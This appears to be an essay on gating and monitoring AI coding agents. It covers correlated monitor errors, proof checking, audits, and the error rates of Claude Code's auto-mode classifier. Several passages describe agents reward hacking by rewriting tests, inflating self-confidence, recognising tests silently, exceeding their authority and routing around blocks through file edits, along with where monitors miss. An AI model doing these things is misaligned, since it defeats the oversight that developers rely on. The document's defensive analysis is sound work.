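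A monitor can pass few of the agent's errors either because it is accurate or because its errors are weakly correlated with the agent's. A monitor with an error rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.3 passes about 25% of the agent's errors. One with an error rate of 20% and no correlation passes 20% of them, but it also rejects 20% of the working patches, compared with about 3% for the first. If a monitor is wrong only once in a thousand cases, the upper limit guarantees that it passes at most 1% of the agent's errors, however strong the correlation.

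### Shared errors between models

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models on the first leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the second leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

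Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but on the first leaderboard this added only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, as agreement rose by more than 5 points if one model of a pair was more accurate by one standard deviation. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although no public statement links the two.

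Some of the link between accuracy and shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer keys, because two good models that both give the true answer to a mislabelled question count as sharing an error. Accurate models also fail mostly on hard questions, which may have one especially plausible wrong answer. The second explanation would be a problem for monitoring, because the errors that remain as models improve would be ones that another good model is likely to make too.

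Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model grades others by comparing their answers with its own. The judge gave too much credit to models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It gave too little credit to stronger models. Kim and colleagues advise measuring the error rate of each model-judge pair against known answers.

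*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how much of the joint error rate comes from correlation. In the study, 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters judged the same true and false claims. The study read each model's verdict both from the probability it assigned to answering "yes" and from a probe on its internal activity. The table shows how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim, split into the two terms of the formula. The last two rows leave out two families with only one model each.

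| Pair | Expected by chance | Added by correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text outputs | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| Probes, same model family | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Probes, different families | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |

Reading internal activity reduced shared errors, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text outputs (0.28 against 0.25). Across all the models, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but hardly changed how often both were wrong. With a second type of probe, pairing different families brought no reduction. The rate of shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would learn much more by measuring a pair than by checking who made the models.

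These models judged fixed claims with their reasoning switched off. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's writing. Errors may be even more correlated when a model judges its own writing, given self-attribution bias and the repeated misreadings in the VeriMap audit.

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models carried only about two votes' worth of independent information. If every pair of judges has the same correlation r, a standard formula for the effective number of judges among n is

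n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges are worth two when r is about 0.44. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.3.

### Better systems make errors that are harder to catch

A monitor that works well on one system may do badly on its successor. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics, it rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same family, which might explain part of the drop, but nearly all the checkers showed the same pattern.

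The comparison used problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the strong models' errors weren't simply on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradict themselves or make other mistakes that are easy to spot. A strong model may overlook one case at the start and then reason consistently from there, so its solution looks sound even though the answer is wrong. Using a stronger checker didn't help much on strong models' solutions, where GPT-4o brought little more benefit than the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

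A developer who upgrades her coding agent but keeps the same monitor may therefore find that the new agent writes fewer broken patches but the monitor misses a larger share of them. In an invented example, the old agent writes 300 broken patches in 1,000 and the monitor catches 68% of them, so 96 get through. The new agent writes 120, but the monitor catches 17%, so about 100 get through. Although the monitor hasn't changed, upgrading the agent hasn't reduced the number of broken patches that reach users.

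### Programs written separately

Engineers studied the same problem in human-written software decades ago. In *N-version programming*, several teams write separate programs from one specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, and developers have begun experimenting with it again because language models make extra versions easy to produce.

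The method depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1985) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, though the experiment is best known from their 1986 journal article. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program, and each version was run on a million simulated inputs. Six versions never failed, and the average version failed on only 0.07% of inputs. But several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level.

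Their published averages show what this means for a vote among three versions. If each version fails independently on 0.07% of inputs, at least two fail together on about

3 × 0.0007² ≈ 0.0000015

or 1.5 inputs in a million. The average across actual sets of three was about 40 in a million. Voting still helped, since a single version failed on about 700 in a million, but it reduced failures about 17-fold instead of the more than 400-fold that independence would have promised.

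Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, blamed casual programming practices and pointed to a study at his own university in which different versions rarely contained identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that faults needn't be identical to cause failures on the same input. In their own experiment, programs had failed together because of apparently unrelated mistakes in different parts of the code. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs, written by a method close to the one Avizienis recommended, which also found that failures weren't independent. The evidence favours Knight and Leveson, since the study from Avizienis's university never tested for independence.

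Another criticism is that Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most versions failed, even if their wrong outputs differed and the system could have detected the disagreement. They replied that a program that gives no output has failed too, because otherwise anyone could make a program perfectly reliable by having it stop every time. Their reply holds for an aircraft, which needs an output at every moment. The criticism has more force for a confidence gate, which can abstain when two programs disagree. Abstaining lowers coverage, but it means that wrong outputs get through only when they match.

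### What each kind of monitor can observe

A monitor is more likely to catch an error if it has information that the system lacked.

| Monitor | What it observes | Errors it may share with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | The patch, in the light of its own training | False beliefs common in training data |
| Reader of internal activations | The system's internal activity | False beliefs that leave no sign of doubt |
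| Tests that run the code | What the code does on the inputs tried | A misunderstood requirement, written into the tests |
| Proof checker | Whether a conclusion follows from what is stated | A misunderstood requirement, written into the formal statement |
| Person | The patch, its purpose and outside experience | Mistakes that look plausible, or that the system's explanation makes plausible |
| Measured outcome | What happened after the action | Whatever the measurement leaves out |

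In the date function example, another model may have the same outdated information. A test that runs the current version on "03/04" gets 4 March, even if the agent and the test's author are both wrong about the function. An engineer might remember that the function changed. If everyone misses the error, wrong dates will start to appear in customers' bookings, which are the most trustworthy evidence of the four but appear only after the damage is done.

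Tests can share errors too. If a test of the OpenLibrary patch were written with the agent's misunderstanding, it might check only that the search fetched the new identifier, and the patch would pass. Knight and Leveson say that people are likely to make the same mistakes when they write test data as when they write programs. Running code supplies new facts, but someone still has to decide which facts to collect and what counts as correct.

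### Readers of internal activations

Monitors that read a system's internal activity are becoming more important because the system's written output may reveal less of its reasoning. Lindsey (2026) describes this concern at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Researchers there found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported a similar change between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A monitor that reads only a model's text would miss this unwritten reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on internal activity, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

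*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's internal activity into text. One model describes the activity in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original activity. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

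Both parts of the autoencoder start as copies of the model they read, so its origin hardly makes it an independent monitor. But it receives information that a reader of the model's text doesn't have, and its training doesn't reward it for approving the model's work. Whether its errors coincide with the model's has to be measured.

Monitors that read a system's internal activity are most promising when the system has information that its output conceals. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, and describes probes that detect this signal. An agent that rewrites a test so that its patch will pass may well represent the difference between doing that and fixing the bug. An agent with an outdated belief about dates has no comparable information to conceal,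 so even a perfect monitor, like perfect introspection, would find only a settled belief.

### Proof checking and the gap that remains

A proof checker can be a very strong monitor even if it contains no knowledge of the subject. Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model can write a theorem and its proof. A small program called the *kernel* then uses fixed rules to check that each step follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms. A persuasive explanation doesn't affect the result. The kernel's error rate on this narrow question is so low that the correlation in the formula hardly matters.

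On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read in a day. But the next day, according to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean community had full confidence in it, for four reasons:

1. Experts had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which belongs to Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library.
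2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, some written by other groups in other programming languages, had accepted the proof.

The results table in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) shows how mechanical proof checking is. One checker, written in Rust, went through the full proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an AI agent, but that does little to weaken them, because the checkers produce the verdicts and other people can rerun the checks.

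The first and third reasons concern what the kernel can't check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such proofs, illustrates the problem with Fermat's last theorem. A natural way to write the theorem in Lean is to say that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. But this statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

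Someone would soon notice this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author adds a condition that no numbers can meet, the theorem doesn't apply to any numbers, and Lean will accept a short, valid proof.

A proof can therefore be some evidence that its statement is right, since many slips would have made the statement false and unprovable. The Xena post gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, whose formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully, and considered the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that they were correct. This check could have come out negative, unlike Roxanne's log of her fuel gauge, but it can't detect slips that make a theorem easier to prove.

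The gap isn't always a mistake. Of 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers one of the conjecture's corollaries. A reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily assume that Lean had checked the main theorem.

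The Riemann hypothesis was an especially favourable case because its statement was already in the library, so a misunderstanding by the model that wrote the proof couldn't have affected it. In other results that autumn, the statement was less independent of the proof's author. In October, models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that no algorithm for a standard logic puzzle can do much better than trying every combination. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), Anthropic's models wrote the Lean proof, other copies of them reviewed it, and AI models also compared it with the printed version. The algorithm in OpenAI's Lean theorem is slightly slower than the one in its paper, but still fast enough to refute the hypothesis.

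Outside volunteers soon did more of this work. Totó Busnello read both companies' formal statements by hand, and Carlos Toledo closed a gap between the theoretical machine in the Lean proofs and the ordinary computer in the papers. Toledo notes that the match between the Lean definition of the hypothesis and the textbook one "remains a reading, not a theorem".

Comparing a paper with its formal proof also reveals less if one model wrote both. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that Claude wrote both the 70-page paper and the roughly 73,000 lines of Lean in Anthropic's proof that two classes of algebraic problems differ. Comparing the two would expose a mistake made in only one. To rule out a misconception present in both, someone has to compare the formal statement with the conjecture as Leslie Valiant posed it in 1979. The reader's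 independence matters most for this step, which takes far less work than checking the proof.

Software has the same gap between what a checker proves and what people want. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. A proof covers every input, not just the ones tried in a test, but it establishes only the property that someone wrote down. For example, a login service might be proven never to read the wrong part of memory and still let in the wrong person.

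### Who checks the monitor?

The researcher Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority, because he doesn't know they are true until he has studied them himself. The same worry applies to any monitor and leads back to the problem of the criterion. If a monitor has to check the agent, something seemingly has to check the monitor, and so on without end.

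Lean's developers have faced a version of this regress. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026 and exposed several in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers. The community already recommended running several checkers, in the hope that they wouldn't share the same bug. This is N-version programming, which relies on the assumption that Knight and Leveson tested. Breitner therefore wrote a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness. Something has to check that proof too, but the new checker still reduces the risk, because a bug would have to get past both the original checking and the proof that no such bug exists.

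For a coding agent, the regress can end when someone observes outcomes. The developer takes a random sample of the patches the monitor approved and counts how many failed in use. This directly measures the error rate among approved patches. She doesn't need a second monitor, nor does she need to know a, b or r, or why the monitor works. She can treat the agent and monitor as a single gate and certify its error rate as she would for any other gate.

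Agreement between monitors can't replace these observations. Gorbett and colleagues prove this using pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If two models each accept both claims, we know they share an error without knowing which claim is true. But if both accept that 61 is more than 72 and reject that it is less, their verdicts are consistent and look the same as those of two models that picked the true claim. Without labels, contradictions can therefore establish a minimum number of shared errors, but nothing can rule out more.

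On three of the claim sets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, after a correction for the models' tendency to say "yes". Contradictions alone proved error rates of only 2% to 11%. Models that have learned to answer opposite claims consistently would produce even fewer contradictions.

Observing an outcome also requires an instrument, such as a log or a customer's complaint, which may be faulty as well, so outcomes don't refute scepticism about all knowledge. The developer can still use them to answer her narrower question, as long as faults in the log don't coincide with the agent's errors. If the agent's patch changes how the service records failures, that condition no longer holds, and she needs a record that the agent can't affect.

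Mathematics has no customers whose complaints would reveal a false theorem, so the regress can end only with people reading short statements and with checkers that many others have tried to break. People can take a long time to find mistakes by reading alone. According to Novaknown, László Babai's algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error in it.

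Outcomes are also of limited use when failures must be extremely rare. Suppose an agent takes a disastrous action once in 1,000 cases, and a monitor misjudges one case in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both fail once in a million cases. With a correlation of 0.1, both fail about once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at such low failure rates. A developer would have to observe about three million cases without a joint failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, and would have to start again if she replaced the agent.

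## Choosing between self-assessment and an outside monitor

An outside monitor costs money, takes time and makes its own mistakes, whereas a coding agent can assess its patch almost for free. A developer can measure a few quantities to choose which of them should decide whether the patch goes live.

### A thousand patches

In an invented example, an agent attempts 1,000 coding tasks and solves 350, matching GPT-5.2-Codex's 35% success rate in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. One gate uses the agent's own confidence and accepts 90% of the working patches and 80% of the broken ones. The 80% figure is pessimistic but not far-fetched, since ordinary reviews in the experiment gave 72% of failing patches at least a 70% chance of success. Another gate runs tests that the agent hasn't seen and accepts 90% of the working patches and 10% of the broken ones. Each working patch that goes live gains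 1 point, and each broken one loses 2.

| Gate | Working patches merged | Broken patches merged | Share that work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, merge everything | 350 | 650 | 35% | −950 |
| Agent's confidence | 315 | 520 | 38% | −725 |
| Tests | 315 | 65 | 83% | +185 |
| Closed, merge nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

With these stakes, a patch is worth merging under Chow's rule only if it has at least a two in three chance of working. The confidence gate raises the share of working patches from 35% to 38%, so the developer would do better to switch the agent off. A gate that accepts 90% of the working patches breaks even if it accepts about 24% of the broken ones.

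Suppose we deduct 0.1 points per task for running the tests. The deductions total 100 points and leave a profit of 85. At 0.185 points per task, the profit is zero. The tests should be compared with merging nothing as well as with the confidence gate, because they beat the gate at any deduction up to 0.91 points per task. At 0.5, for example, the tests would lose 315 points, which is better than the gate's loss of 725 but worse than merging nothing.

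### Six questions to ask in order

The developer can work through these questions:

1. Does she have outcome labels for comparable cases?
2. Does the confidence score discriminate between right and wrong on those cases?
3. Will the cases in use resemble the labelled ones?
4. Can someone undo a mistaken action?
5. Is the system free of any reward for passing the gate?
6. Does the available monitor err on different cases from the system?

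If the first five answers are yes, the score alone is enough for the decision, with a threshold set from the labels. A monitor is then worth adding only if it prevents more loss than it costs.

Without outcome labels, she doesn't know the acceptance rates in the example for either the agent or the tests, and buying a monitor doesn't solve this problem. To get labels, she can have the agent propose patches while engineers decide what to merge, and record how the patches turn out. A run of 300 accepted cases without an error would certify an error rate of at most about 1%.

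If the score doesn't separate correct patches from incorrect ones, rescaling it won't help, and she has to treat all patches alike or hand them to a monitor. The confidence gate in the example has an AUROC of only 0.55. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) shows how erratic a gate can become when scores bunch together. It assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong acceptance and 0.1 to a perfect review, so the gate should accept answers that score at least 90%. On a set of mathematics problems, recalibration lowered one Qwen model's highest score from 90.0015% to 89.9516%, and the share of answers the gate accepted fell from 73% to zero.

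Sending everything to review can also be the right response to a weak score. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) studied gates that use an offline evaluation to decide whether to release a product change, drop it, or try it on some users first. On 183 past changes from a public archive, the evaluation scores were weak predictors of how users would respond, and the gate sent every change to a trial.

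Cases in use can differ from the labelled ones even if both gates keep their acceptance rates. If the agent moves to harder work and solves only 150 tasks in 1,000, the tests pass 135 working patches and 85 broken ones, for a total of −35 points before their cost. If a better agent solves 900, merging everything earns 700 points and using the tests earns 790 before their cost, so the tests are worth using only if they cost less than 0.09 points per task. A "no" to the third question therefore means labelling a fresh sample and recalculating the totals.

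The loss of 2 points assumes that an engineer can revert a bad patch. If the patch permanently deletes customers' records, the loss might be 20 points, and the tests' 65 mistakes would turn their net gain into a net loss of 985. Even the tests produce a net gain only if a broken patch loses less than about 4.8 times what a working one gains. When nobody can undo the action, the developer needs a much stricter check beforehand or should leave the decision to a person.

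A system that gains by passing the gate has an incentive to inflate its score. Once it learns to do so, the acceptance rates measured earlier no longer apply. If the agent started endorsing every patch, the confidence gate's total would fall to −950. The score of a system with this incentive should therefore not count toward opening the gate.

The last question is whether the monitor catches this agent's own broken patches. Suppose the tests caught 90% of the bugs an engineer planted but catch only 60% of the agent's, because whoever wrote the tests misread the requirements in the same way the agent did. Relying on them would mean merging 260 broken patches and losing 205 points. If the answer is no, look for a monitor with different information, since another one like it would mostly add cost. Another model can sometimes provide a different view. On one command-line task in Suvarna and colleagues'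 study, only one of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 attempts worked. Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of them as successes, while GLM-5.2 identified the one that worked.

### Self-assessment that can only add caution

A developer can also require both high confidence from the agent and passing tests before a patch is merged. Whatever the agent reports, this design can't merge a broken patch that the tests would have stopped. If the agent always reports 99% confidence, merging depends only on the tests.

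If the agent and the tests make their mistakes independently, both approve about 284 working patches and 52 broken ones, for a total of about 180 points. That is slightly less than the total with the tests alone, because the agent loses more points by rejecting working patches than it saves by rejecting broken ones. But the developer has to test only the 835 patches that the agent endorses. With 0.1 points subtracted per test, the net total rises from 85 to 96. If the agent endorses all 65 of the broken patches that the tests miss, the net total falls to 70.

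Many systems do the opposite, acting when the agent is confident and sending only doubtful cases to a monitor, so approval from either one is enough. In the example, the system deploys 835 patches untested. It tests the other 165, and about 32 working patches and 13 broken ones pass. The total is about −720, hardly better than with no tests, because the system never tests the 520 broken patches that the agent was confident about.

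Kaddour and colleagues combined an agent's own forecasts by taking the lower of its estimates from before and after the work. Using this instead of the later estimate alone cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude Opus 4.5. The lower estimate was usually right, as one would expect when most patches fail.

An agent can also add caution by stopping to ask. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. But a needless question does little harm, and the absence of a question need not count as approval.

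### Saving the monitor for what nobody can undo

In the same study, Claude classified nearly a million individual actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, often without seeing what happened outside the conversation, and labeled only 0.8% of them irreversible. At that rate, if a careful human review adds 5 points, reviewing only the irreversible actions would add 40 points per 1,000 actions, and reviewing all of them would add 5,000.

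The choice of which actions to review shouldn't depend on the agent's confidence. OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses a *sandbox*, a restricted environment in which it can edit certain files and run local commands but can't reach the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and denies 7. Codex then finds a safer way in 4 of the denied cases and asks the user in the other 3.

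Trębacz and colleagues separate the reviewer from the main agent because training the agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat approval as one more obstacle. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic test cases in which agents exceeded their instructions. They don't present the reviewer as protection against a model that hides its intentions, which could write an innocent-looking request or do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

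### Random audits of accepted cases

Engineers who review only the patches an agent flags can overestimate how well it recognizes its own mistakes. In the example, the agent doubts 165 patches, and 130 of them are broken, so an engineer who checks only these finds that its doubts are right 79% of the time. But the agent accepted 80% of all the broken patches. If she instead checked a random tenth of the 835 accepted patches, she would find about 52 broken ones among 84.

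*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) calls low-confidence errors *known unknowns* and high-confidence errors *unknown unknowns*. In its example, an image classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Asking people to check only the pictures that the classifier labels with low confidence would not reveal that mistake.

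Random audits are also the way to notice that a gate has stopped working. Schultzberg points out that a gate cuts off some of the outcome data it depends on. Before the gate exists, a company tests every change on users. Afterwards, it sees results only for the changes that the gate sends to a trial. If high evaluation scores stop leading to satisfied users, the results of those trials can look the same as before. Schultzberg's remedy is to run trials on a random fraction of the changes that the gate would have released without one.

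Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, turn such audits into a guarantee that needs no assumption about how the data change. Their system helps pathologists label the cells in images of tissue, which come in batches:

1. For each cell, the model lists the types that it considers plausible.
2. If the list has more than one type, a pathologist settles the matter later. Otherwise the system can accept the model's answer without review.
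3. Pathologists also label a random 10% of every batch, whatever the model's confidence.
4. If the lists omit the true type too often in this sample, the system makes later lists longer, and so accepts fewer answers.

In experiments on pancreas, lung and ovary tissue, the long-run error rate stayed below the 10% target while up to 70% of cells skipped review. But this rate is measured over all cells, so if 70% skip review, up to 14% of those could be wrong. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so a sudden change in the tissue can cause a burst of errors before the lists adjust.

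Audits needn't sample every case at the same rate. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) lets the chance of an audit depend on anything known beforehand, such as the kind of action, but not on the unknown label. A standard way to correct for uneven sampling is to weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a failure found among cases audited 5% of the time counts as 20. Weighting can't correct for leaving out confident cases entirely. Error estimates from the paper's method remain valid even if a developer checks them every day and stops whenever she likes, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval.

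But audits find problems late. If a new library version starts breaking some of the agent's patches and the developer audits 5% of accepted patches, about 20 broken patches will have gone live, on average, by the time she finds the first. That may be tolerable for patches she can revert.

### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

Most learning algorithms improve by making mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, ask what an agent can do when one mistake may be final. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Let μ be the probability that an action avoids catastrophe in its round. The chance of surviving all the rounds is the product of these probabilities, so an agent that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds survives only 37% of the time. The agent's *regret*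 is the gap between the mentor's chance of survival and its own:

R = ∏ μ(mentor's action) − ∏ μ(agent's action)

The agent never observes μ, and can learn only from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues want the regret to approach zero as T grows, while the agent asks in an ever smaller share of rounds. They make three assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy and answers whenever the agent asks.
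- What the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, using the mentor's action for input x′ on input x lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable.

The third assumption is essential. They prove that without it, any agent that asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds has a worst-case regret approaching 1, meaning that in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small regions, each with its own safe action. Advice about one region doesn't help the agent choose an action in another, so it has to guess in every region where it hasn't asked.

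With all three assumptions, a fairly simple algorithm succeeds. It asks at random in a small share of rounds to learn which policy the mentor follows, and this limits how often it acts differently from the mentor. It also asks whenever no earlier input on which the mentor took the proposed action is close enough to the present one, which limits the damage from any single difference. The agent's confidence in its action doesn't decide either kind of question. Leaving out constants and slower-growing factors, the bounds are

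regret ≤ T^(−1/(2n+1))

share of rounds with a question ≤ T^(−1/(4n+2))

where n is the number of features that describe an input. With one feature, the number of rounds has to grow 64-fold to halve the second bound. With ten, it has to grow about 4.4 trillion-fold. The algorithm may do better in practice than its worst case, but a coding task has far more than ten relevant features, so the theorem says little about how often a real agent would have to ask.

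The second assumption can also fail without warning. If the distance measure doesn't account for the library version in a bug report, the agent will treat the report as familiar and apply advice that is no longer safe.

A sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025), extends the approach to agents that must also do useful work. It compares the agent with a mentor who begins from the same starting point, so ruining its prospects early counts against the agent even if it then makes the best of what remains. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average shortfall per round and its rate of asking for help both approach zero. In both papers, though, the agent ends up only about as safe as its mentor.

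### A separate model that approves an agent's actions

A coding agent's outside monitor is usually its user, who approves commands one at a time. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and many users probably click without reading. In August 2026, Anthropic therefore began making *auto mode* the default on most of its plans. In this mode, a separate model approves commands.

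Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design. Actions that only read files run without a check, and so do edits inside the project, which developers can review and reverse. Everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier built on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it checks again, this time reasoning before it decides. After a block, the agent usually tries a safer way, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

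The classifier and the agent are both Claude models, so any independence has to come from what the classifier sees. Anthropic shows it the user's messages and the agent's commands, but removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade it to approve a command. Adding the explanations and the commands' outputs made the classifier worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions.

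Anthropic published these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full system | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, but that request didn't authorise it to overwrite the project's history.

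Anthropic later compared auto mode with people. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, one of the permission prompts contained a dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode stopped 89% of them. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual.

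In the published counts, auto mode missed 116 of the commands. The testers caught only 6 of those, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that auto mode stopped. A second check by people like these testers would have reduced the misses only from 11% to 10.4%.

The error rates don't carry over to every kind of work. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on tasks that deliberately left the limits of the agent's authority unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded those limits. More than a third of the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which the classifier never examines. When an agent lacked the usual command for a clean-up, it often got the same result by editing a file. Even among the actions it examined, the classifier missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the legitimate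 ones. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since these tests, partly by giving it more information about the project.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They may review plans better than single commands, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans and only 3% of its permission prompts. But people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, and Anthropic's study didn't test whether they would spot a dangerous one.
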